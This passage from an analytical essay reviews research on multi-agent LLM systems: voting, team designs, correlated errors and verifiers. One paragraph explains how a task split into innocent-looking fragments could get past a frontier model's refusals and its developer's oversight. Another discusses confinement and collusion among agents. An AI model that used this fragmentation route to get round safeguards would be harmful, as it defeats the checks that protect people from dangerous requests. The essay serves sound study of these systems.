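MAKER beat single models only in a test that did not let them use tools. Pushkin and Abbé note that models that fail to write out every move can write a short Python program that produces the whole solution. Anyone who just wanted the puzzle solved would use the program. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle to measure how far models can carry out steps by themselves, which is reasonable, but ordinary agents usually have a command line. MAKER's advantage should therefore matter most for long tasks made up of many small judgements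 that can't be reduced to code.

### What the puzzle made easy

The result depends on several conditions, and the Towers of Hanoi meets all of them unusually well.

People decided what counted as a step and what each agent needed to know. Meyerson and colleagues assume the steps are given, and treat the automatic discovery of good decompositions as a separate open question. They also gave every agent the solution method, in which the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves it alone. They chose this method because the models produce it most often, so the models could describe how to solve the puzzle. But the researchers checked that the method worked and built the system around it.

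Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one. It amplifies whatever tendency the copies already have, so if a copy is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, more votes make the result worse. Suppose that p is 0.4 and all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. According to Aksu's threshold theorem, majority voting on a yes-or-no question can reach any level of reliability if p is above one half, but can never improve on p if it is not.

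Finally, the errors have to be nearly independent. Copies of one model share their training, so they may well share their mistakes.

### A short puzzle that defeated voting

Pushkin and Abbé tested first-to-ahead-by-3 voting on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of squares has n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours by sliding checkers into the empty square or jumping them into it over a single checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is only 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. Pushkin and Abbé put a winning strategy in the prompt and gave each agent one move, as Meyerson and colleagues had done, but did not use MAKER's filter for suspect answers.

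The agents ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. With 11 checkers a side, they solved the puzzle 14% of the time without voting and 76% of the time with it. With voting, they solved it 16% of the time at 12 checkers a side and never at 13.

The failures came from a few steps. When o4-mini had to write out a long row of identical red checkers with one more added, it tended to leave one out, making the board too short. It did this more than half the time on the hardest steps and made hardly any mistakes elsewhere. More votes on those steps only confirmed the wrong answer, and because each agent worked in isolation, no later agent could notice and correct it.

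A stronger model did not remove the problem. Pushkin and Abbé ran GPT-5.2, an OpenAI flagship model, at low reasoning effort. Using voting, it solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers a side and 96% of the time with 16, but never with 15 or 17. Anyone who tested only 14 and 16 would have thought the system was reliable.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the agents some context back. When copies disagree about a move, their system, LEAD, has them predict the next eight positions instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote among the overlapping predictions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, using about 4.7 times as many tokens as plain voting. So the smallest subtask is not always the best, and in this case the best size depended on the model's particular weaknesses.

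Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models fail on largely different steps, so a mixed team might outvote mistakes that copies of one model cannot. They did not build such a team.

Aksu also analyses using a verifier to pick from many attempts, which can work even when right answers are rare. Accepting an answer multiplies its odds of being right by the verifier's rate of accepting right answers divided by its rate of accepting wrong ones. If an agent is right only 1% of the time, and a test passes 99% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, the test will accept an answer after about 92 attempts on average, and that answer will have a 91% chance of being right. Voting on the same problem would almost certainly pick a wrong answer if the errors tended to agree. Weak agents should therefore be much more useful on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a password that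 opens a file, than on problems where the copies can only consult each other.

### Planning and discovery

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is coming up with ideas and plans, from execution, which is carrying them out. They designed the Hanoi experiment to test only execution. They call it an open question whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

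The paper makes a small start on planning in an appendix, which describes a version of MAKER in which the agents divide up the task themselves. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. More agents then vote on the solutions and on how to combine them. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with a success rate of about 95%, better in both cases than a single agent.

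This goes beyond the main experiment, because no person decided how to split the problem. But multiplication has a standard textbook method, so a model only has to recall how to break it up. Models voting on a new research problem would have much less to guide them. There may be many reasonable ways to divide the problem, and the most popular may be the obvious one that has already failed. Meyerson and colleagues warn that steps requiring insight may carry uncertainty that no amount of voting can remove, and that a system would need some way to judge whether two differently worded ideas are the same.

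They are nevertheless very optimistic, writing that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for assembly into superintelligent systems. Their experiment does not support so strong a claim. It made GPT-4.1 mini dependable over a million repetitions of something the model could already do 99.9% of the time, but gave it no new ability. This is far from Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but it is still useful evidence against the view that weak models cannot carry out long plans because their errors must add up.

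Meyerson and colleagues also argue that extreme decomposition would make AI safer, because an agent that handles one small step has very little influence and is easy to confine and audit, and copies that vote without contact have few chances to collude. This is plausible for a company that runs the whole system and wants to keep it under control. The experiment contains no sign of agents organising themselves, since they never communicate and an ordinary program passes the work along and counts the votes.

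An agent that sees only one step cannot tell what the whole task is for. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model may not recognize a harmless-looking fragment of one. Someone might also get the plan from a frontier model with a single innocent-sounding request, then have a small open-weight model carry it out over millions of calls on rented machines. The frontier model's developer would see only that request.

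## Google's controlled comparison of single agents and teams

Meyerson and colleagues could cut the Towers of Hanoi into a million steps and have an ordinary program pass the position from one agent to the next. Most work does not come with such a plan, so a team of agents has to divide the job and keep its members informed. Every message uses computing power that a single agent could have spent on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured when a team does better than a single agent despite this overhead.

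Researchers at Google and MIT gave single agents and teams the same tasks, tools and instructions, and tried to give them the same computing budget. The first version of their paper covered 180 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, and a 2026 revision extended this to 260. They used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). The best were at or near the frontier in late 2025, while GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already below it.

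### Four ways to organise a team

In the *independent* design, three agents attempt the task without any contact, and a final step pastes their outputs together without comparing them. In the *centralised* design, an orchestrator gives subtasks to three agents, reads what they return and decides what to ask for next, for up to five rounds. The agents never talk to each other. In the *decentralised* design, there is no orchestrator, and three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus. The *hybrid* design has an orchestrator and also lets the agents send each other a limited number of messages.

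A turn in the table below is one round of reasoning and response. The figures are averages over all the models and benchmarks.

| Design | Turns per task | Tasks solved | Tasks solved per token (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% | 0.35 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 0.20 |

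The last column is hard to reconcile with equal budgets. A centralised team solved almost as many tasks as a single agent but only a third as many per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues say they matched the tokens spent on reasoning, so the messages between agents may have used additional tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which on average still did no better than single agents.

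### Where teams helped and where they hurt

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The changes in brackets are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
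| Workbench | Office work with many tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

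A finance question is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger, another the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, while the orchestrator combines their reports. A single agent works through the same sources one after another, and in the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, it did not search widely enough.

PlanCraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the last. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The team used so much of its budget on messages that each agent had too little left to reason about the task.

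MAKER got all of its million strictly sequential moves right, although Kim and colleagues conclude that teams are bad at sequential work. It succeeded because voting among several copies overruled the mistakes of individual agents. A program also gave MAKER's agents an exact record of the position, whereas the PlanCraft agents had to describe the situation to one another in ordinary language, which loses information. The losses of 39% to 70% therefore show how much a bad division of labour hurts performance, but not that a team could never do the work. Somebody has to find a good division, though, and in MAKER people found it.

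### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could already do about 45% of the tasks. They got this figure by fitting a formula to all 260 results. In its standardised units, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score)

which reaches zero at 0.17, or about 45% on the ordinary scale. Their explanation is that a team pays roughly the same price for coordination however good its members are, but has less to gain when one member could have done the job alone.

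Teams do not always help when a single agent does poorly. Single agents scored below 45% on both Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus, and most team designs did only slightly better or did worse. On Finance-Agent, where single agents did about equally badly, every team design improved the score by more than half because the work can be divided into parts. So weak agents benefit from working in a team when a task is too hard for one of them and can be divided.

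The 45% ceiling is uncertain. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be correlated. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the ceiling was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They still call the ceiling their most robust finding because another term stayed significant. That term shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easier for a team, which is a different claim.

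They also report that the rule held in 94% of cases on the two coding benchmarks. That figure matches 15 of 16 cases if a gain means that the best of the four teams beat the single agent. But each score on these benchmarks comes from only 20 tasks. A single agent that scores low by chance will probably lose to the best of four teams, and one that scores high by chance probably won't, so a pattern like the ceiling would appear to some extent even if there were no ceiling.

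### Error amplification

According to the study's abstract, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures cause, not of how many more tasks the teams fail. Independent teams fail 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams fail about as often as single agents.

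The designs still differ in how they handle errors. An independent team has nobody to check its work, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the final answer. An orchestrator reads each report first and can notice when two disagree or one leaves something out. Centralised teams left out necessary context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with as much as 25.2% for single agents. Misread messages and conflicting assignments were more common in hybrid teams, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

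The agents in this study's independent teams worked in isolation, as MAKER's copies did, but no vote was taken on their answers. The 17.2 figure is therefore a poor guide to a population that has a vote or an automatic test at the end. Error amplification also did little to predict performance, and had no significant effect on the results once the formula took other measures of coordination into account.

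### How much the formula explains

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, presented the work as the first quantitative scaling principles for AI agent systems. The revised formula has 20 terms. When fitted to four fifths of the results and used to predict the rest, it accounted for about 37% of the variation (cross-validated R² = 0.373). The first version, which used four benchmarks, had an R² of 0.513.

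Most of that 37% comes from how capable the model is, how many tools the task involves and how many agents there are. A formula with only those three obvious factors reaches 36.0%, so the measurements of messages, overhead and redundancy together add about one percentage point.

The formula is better at ranking designs. On held-out cases from the benchmarks used to fit it, it picked the best design 87% of the time, against 20% for random choice. It did worse on new models. When Kim and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted each time that the hybrid design would perform best, but that design never did. The study is more useful as a large set of careful comparisons than as a basis for calculating what a million agents could do.

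### Can a team of weaker models beat one stronger model?

Kim and colleagues give a score for every model in every design on the two coding benchmarks, so a team can be compared with a single copy of the next stronger model from the same company. The weaker model's team won only one of the twelve comparisons, even with the best of the four team designs picked after the fact. In that win, a team of GPT-5 mini agents solved nine of the 20 Terminal-Bench tasks, while a single GPT-5 solved six. Two pairs tied, and in the other nine the stronger model working alone won by 5 to 30 percentage points.

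A single GPT-5 nano agent solved 5% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best GPT-5 nano teams solved 35%. That was still less than a single GPT-5 mini, which solved 40%, or a single GPT-5, which solved 65%.

On the finance benchmark, by contrast, teams of weaker models seem to have beaten stronger single models. Centralised teams averaged 63.1% across all nine models, while single agents running OpenAI's three models, which score highest on a general index of ability, averaged 46.5%. Kim and colleagues also report about 64% for teams of Anthropic's models and 74% for teams of Google's. The company figures are only approximate, since they don't average out to the overall one, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

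Web research gives a smaller example. A centralised team of Gemini 3 Flash agents found 48% of the answers on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 36% for one Gemini 3 Pro agent and 45% for one GPT-5.2 agent. But the three models have the same score on the general index, so the team's agents were not much weaker than the single agents.

Other researchers have also found that teams of small models can beat larger single models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an orchestrator with a few specialised helpers, all built on small models, that outperformed much larger single models on tool-heavy tasks, even when the larger models also had the tools. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a team using a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% on a set of hard arithmetic problems, against 60.4% for a single 72-billion-parameter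 model, though the comparison does not show that the team was cheaper to run.

A population might also mix a few strong agents with many weak ones. Kim and colleagues tested small mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. In decentralised teams, one GPT-5 agent and two GPT-5 nano agents scored 51%, as good as three GPT-5 agents, and one Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two Sonnet 3.7 agents did slightly better than three Sonnet 4.5 agents. One Gemini 2.5 Pro with two Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did worse. Centralised teams lost an average of 12.6 points when they included a weaker model. Kim and colleagues found that a strong model was more useful as a helper than as the orchestrator, but *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports the opposite. It is therefore unclear which role someone with only a little access to a frontier model should give it.

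If teams win by using more computing power, the fair comparison is with a single agent that uses the same amount. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) fixed the total number of calls to the model and used the same automatic search to improve the instructions of both the team and the single agent. The team had no advantage. An operator who already has a good model therefore has reason to hesitate before buying more agents. The result matters less to someone who cannot get a better model, because they can only choose between a team of weak agents and one weak agent.

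### Larger teams and the inverted U

Most of the teams in Google's study had three working agents. In a smaller test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. Kim and colleagues fitted the growth in turns to

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with the 7.2 that a single agent used. With a fixed budget, each agent gets less and less room to think, and Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four.

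Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, studied group size in a simpler setting. Between one and eight copies of a model took turns in a discussion, each with its own personality and field of expertise. After three rounds, the first agent wrote the answer. Every agent read everything the others had written, so the total amount of reading grew roughly with the square of the group's size. Four agents produce 12 replies in three rounds and, if all replies are the same length, read the equivalent of 78 replies by the time the group has an answer. Eight agents produce 24 replies and read the equivalent of 300.

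With Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two open-weight models from 2024, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the number of agents grew. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 72B got 61% right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues padded every discussion to the same length with filler text, so longer reading alone cannot explain the fall. But the sample was small, with 17 questions per subject, each run three times, and the drop from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51.

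The smaller versions of the same models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did steadily worse as the group grew. This qualifies Google's finding that teams help most where a single agent does badly. GPT-5 nano is weak by the standards of late 2025 but far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, so agents may need some minimum capability to use each other's work. *The More the Better?* (2026) found something similar when it tested agents on finding two kinds of defect in financial review. Teams running on Qwen3.5 27B or Claude Haiku 5.5 found more of the harder, "masked" defects than a single agent did. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 9B, showed no clear gain, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so well alone that a team had no room to improve. The teams also raised more false alarms on three of the four models.

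Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested up to 32 Kimi K2 agents on web development. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which the researchers consider the most efficient size. But total token use rose with every agent added, and in this part of the study they did not measure whether larger teams wrote better software.

None of these experiments comes near a million agents, and they probably underestimate what a large population could do. The square law applies when every agent reads everything. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Qian and colleagues in which agents passed information only to their neighbours in a network, and performance kept improving, though ever more slowly, as the system grew to hundreds or thousands of agents. Agents working on separate tasks don't need to communicate, so the limit of three or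 four applies to the size of each team, not the number of teams.

### When to split a task

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of what makes a task divisible. Yuan and colleagues represent a finished task as a network in which each step is linked to every earlier step it actually depends on. Some links are the only connection between two parts of the network. They call these links *bridge edges* and argue that they are the right places to hand work to another agent, because very little information has to cross them.

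Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing team methods on two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On two coding benchmarks, where steps are tightly connected, the single agent beat all three teams with both models. On research and everyday assistance, the teams mostly did better. They then built a system, SAIGE, that creates a new agent only where it predicts a bridge edge. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent on coding and beat every other method on the other tasks.

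The number of useful agents depended on the tasks. The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridge edges on average, and cutting a network at that many bridges leaves between three and four pieces. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53.6 on these tasks alone, 62.5 with up to two agents, 71.8 with up to four and 64.0 with up to six. The six-agent version used almost twice as many tokens as the four-agent one. Letting agents create agents of their own also lowered the score.

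DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GPT-5.6 Luna on all four benchmarks when each worked alone. But a SAIGE team of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents beat a single GPT-5.6 Luna on everyday tasks, by 71.8 to 62.3, and on research, by 55.2 to 52.8. The team lost on both coding benchmarks. Good organisation can therefore make up for a small gap in ability when the work can be divided. The model itself found where to divide the work, which MAKER's agents did not have to do in the main experiment, though people still wrote the procedure the SAIGE team followed.

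### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, expert annotators read records of agent teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the full collection holds 1,642 records from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams.

The 14 failures fall into three groups. The first comes from flaws in the system's design, such as an agent ignoring its role or not knowing when to stop. The second consists of breakdowns between agents, such as restarting conversations, wandering off the task, withholding information or disregarding what another agent said. In the third, the team stops too early or doesn't check its result properly.

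Stronger models might not solve this. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), wrote that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the organisation is flawed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of their study also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, which were not enough on their own. This counts against the idea that a large population would start working well as soon as its members improved a little. It also means that some apparent weakness in small models comes from poor organisation, which somebody could fix without a better model.

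Checking seems to be the most important of these problems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 categories to agents that carried out investigations, and found that the failure that best separated unsuccessful runs from successful ones was an agent approving a wrong result. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, agents did this in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, they did it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. If an automatic test could check the results, weak agents would not have to judge them.

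Most of the teams in Cemri and colleagues' collection share a workspace and serve one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that keep private information and act for different people. A few of the 14 failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur among such agents. Others become more severe, and new ones appear that are possible only when agents have separate owners, because an act that is loyal to one person may fail another. A large population assembled from many people's agents would have to overcome these failures too.

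## The Ringelmann study: how much copies of one model add

Google's comparison found that a team that divides a task among its members uses much of its computing power on coordination. Copies of a model can avoid most of that overhead if each attempts the whole task separately and a vote or a test then picks one of their answers. Whether many weak copies can match a strong model this way depends mainly on whether they make the same mistakes and whether anybody can recognise a right answer.

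### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and adding voters brings it closer to 100%. The majority is right only about 2% of the time if each voter is right 40% of the time, and adding voters then makes it worse. MAKER's vote on each move in the Towers of Hanoi relied on the same effect.

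When a question has many possible answers, the right one wins a vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. If an agent solves an arithmetic problem 10% of the time and its errors are scattered over hundreds of different numbers, a large vote among its copies would still pick the right answer, but it would fail if 15% of the agent's answers were the same wrong number.

For AI agents, the doubtful assumption is independence, since copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. Survey statisticians, who have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, use a formula that converts N correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

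N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two voters, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If N voters are independent and each has a chance p of being right, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ N. A correlation of r between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1) × r, so the group is only as dependable as a smaller group of independent voters.

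At r = 0.2, 1,000 copies count as about five independent ones, and so do a million, because the equivalent number of independent copies can never exceed 1 ÷ r. With that correlation, the majority of the 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time would be right only about two thirds of the time, and the majority of a million such voters would hardly do better.

### Thirty agents that count as one or two

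*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured the effective size of teams of AI agents. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who published measurements in 1913 showing that the more people pulled on a rope together, the less each of them added.

Their law lets the correlation fall as the team grows:

effective size ÷ N = 1 ÷ (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−β))

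The parameter c sets the level of correlation, and β describes how quickly it falls as agents are added. If β is 0, the correlation stays at c however many agents there are, and the effective size cannot exceed 1 ÷ c, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call a hard ceiling. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of agents. At β = 0.25, for example, doubling it takes about sixteen times as many agents. The effective size grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents only if β is 1 or more.

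Most experiments used three small open-weight models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small reasoning model (Qwen3-8B) and Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None of the teams included a frontier model. The tasks were 724 difficult multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 arithmetic word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

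Up to 30 copies answered each question separately and then revised their answers twice, and the most common final answer became the group's answer. In the debate condition, each agent read all the others' answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent reread only its own answer, and in the placebo condition, each read answers to unrelated questions. The main measure of effective size was the variety of the final answers, which is 1 if all 30 agents agree and 30 if every answer is different.

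These are the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | One agent, share right | 30 agents after debate | 30 agents after self-correction | Effective size after debate | Effective size after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 1.79 | 6.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 1.15 | 1.29 |

The fitted correlations c for debate were 0.85, 0.57 and 0.81, and β was practically zero on all three tasks. The ceilings were therefore about 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 agents. The same kind of fit gives a correlation of 0.12 for Ringelmann's rope-pullers.

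Only the arithmetic problems look better, and only when the agents did not read each other's answers. The effective size then reached about six, with β around 0.25. But much of the variety in the agents' answers consisted of different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the effective size based on whether each agent was right or wrong, it had a hard ceiling of at most 1.6 agents in every condition on every task.

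The improvement from 10% to 28% on arithmetic came from letting each agent review its own work. Agents that debated did no better than agents that only reread their own work, and a single agent's accuracy hardly depended on the size of its team. Debate also used 10 to 46 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

Debate did help individual agents, which switched from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse. But it also made them agree on mistakes, and no voting rule can correct a unanimous mistake. After debate, all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer to 48% of the science questions, compared with 11% with the placebo text.

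Most of the correlation was there before the agents communicated. On MMLU-Hard, agreement between their first answers was already about 0.97. If the model strongly favours one answer to a question, nearly all 30 copies will choose it. Bertalanič and Fortuna write at one point that independent samples have zero correlation by construction, but this is true only in the sense that one copy's answer doesn't influence another's. They sampled at a fairly low randomness setting and expect that a higher one would raise the ceiling somewhat.

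Better models had lower ceilings. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B, which got 87% of MMLU-Hard right on its own, counted as 1.02 agents. Part of this effect is harmless, since copies that all know the right answer will agree. For someone hoping to overcome a model's weakness, the problem is agreement on the questions it gets wrong.

A law fitted to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for up to 30 agents with an average error of 5% to 12%. The older formula with a constant correlation did almost as well, at 7% to 14%. Neither has been tested on anything near a million agents, and the agents in this study had no tools and no division of labour. Even so, there seems little reason for the ceiling to rise with more copies, because each new copy has the same weights.

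### Different models, fewer messages and verifiers

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing different models raised the ceiling. Mixed teams of Qwen, Llama and Ministral had a ceiling of 1.86 on MMLU-Hard, compared with 1.18 for Qwen alone. On GSM-Hard the ceiling rose from 1.74 to 2.85, and on GPQA Diamond from 1.24 to 1.80. But β stayed at zero, so the mixed teams still had a ceiling, and the results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that only mixing different models "escapes the hard-ceiling regime".

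Qwen is also a flattering comparison, because its copies agreed with each other more than those of the other two models. This is the effective size of each kind of team, measured with 30 debating agents:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B only | Llama-3.1-8B only | Ministral-8B only | Ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

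Ministral alone did better than the mixture on all three tasks. The mixed teams answered only 200 questions per task, though, so small differences may mean little. On MMLU-Hard, the mixed team got 44.5% of its questions right, while Qwen got 57.9% on the full set.

Models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, and being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI models grading other models' work were about as correlated when they came from different providers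 as when they came from the same one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a population that could check its answers would have done far better than one that could only vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among different models works well when their wrong answers are scattered. Even then, the error rate can't fall below the share of questions on which every model makes the same plausible mistake.

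Reducing contact between agents helped a little. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agreement depends on the number of peers an agent reads per round multiplied by the number of rounds. Reading two peers for three rounds had about the same effect as reading one peer for six. If an agent with a minority answer has a 5% chance of switching each time it reads the most popular one, about 54% of the original disagreement is left after 12 readings and about 5% after 58, the equivalent of reading 29 peers for two rounds. When each agent read one peer per round, β reached 0.17 on the arithmetic problems and 0.06 on MMLU-Hard. Even at 0.17, doubling the effective size takes nearly 60 times as many agents.

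The Ringelmann study did not test verifiers, but it predicts that an independent verifier would raise the ceiling and that a copy of the same model would not.

### Repeated sampling with a verifier

With a verifier, as in Aksu's analysis, one right answer is enough. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of finding a solution in 100 tries and about a 99% chance in 500. More tries don't help if the model's chance of success is zero.

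*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made this approach well known. As *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) summarises it, the share of problems solved rises steeply with the number of samples, especially for weaker models, until picking out the right sample becomes the hard part.

Suvarna and colleagues repeated the exercise with agents that work on a computer's command line. They gave two small models with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, 32 fresh attempts at each task and graded the attempts with the task's own tests. They call their strong model, GLM-5.2, a frontier model, although it was behind the best closed models.

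| Benchmark | Tmax-9B, one try | Tmax-9B, 32 tries | GLM-5.2, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (100 tasks) | 55.1% | 84.0% | 72.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) | 31.5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

So 32 tries by a small model matched or beat one try by a much stronger model. GLM-5.2 also improved with repetition, solving 92.0% of the TBLite tasks with 32 tries.

The harder benchmark also shows the limit of adding copies. If every task had been equally difficult for Tmax-9B, at 31.5% per try, the chance of failing all 32 attempts at a task would have been about 1 in 180,000. But it failed all 32 on 38% of the tasks. Extra copies only help on tasks that a model sometimes solves, and an average success rate doesn't separate these from tasks it never solves. Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chances at 88% on a task involving a websocket connection, then failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 solved the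 same task in 26 of 32 attempts.

Without the tests, much of the benefit disappeared. Qwen3.5-9B solved 85.0% of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts. When it had to choose its own best attempt, it chose a successful one only 54.2% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a random pick and 64.6% when GLM-5.2 chose. On one task, it judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. Small models are therefore at a greater disadvantage where there is no outside check, because they are worse at both finding answers and recognising them.

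In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI found a similar limit among stronger models. They gave successive frontier models, most of them released by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and March 2026, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. On 12 very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped making progress in a simulated cyberattack with a budget of 100 million tokens. On all six benchmarks used to compare generations, newer models solved tasks that older ones did not solve at any budget tested.

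Splitting a fixed budget among parallel attempts worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks in which the agent changes files or systems and has to build on its earlier work.

### What a crowd of small models costs

Numbers are only a substitute for ability if they are affordable. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v and it succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a verified success is

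(a + v) ÷ p

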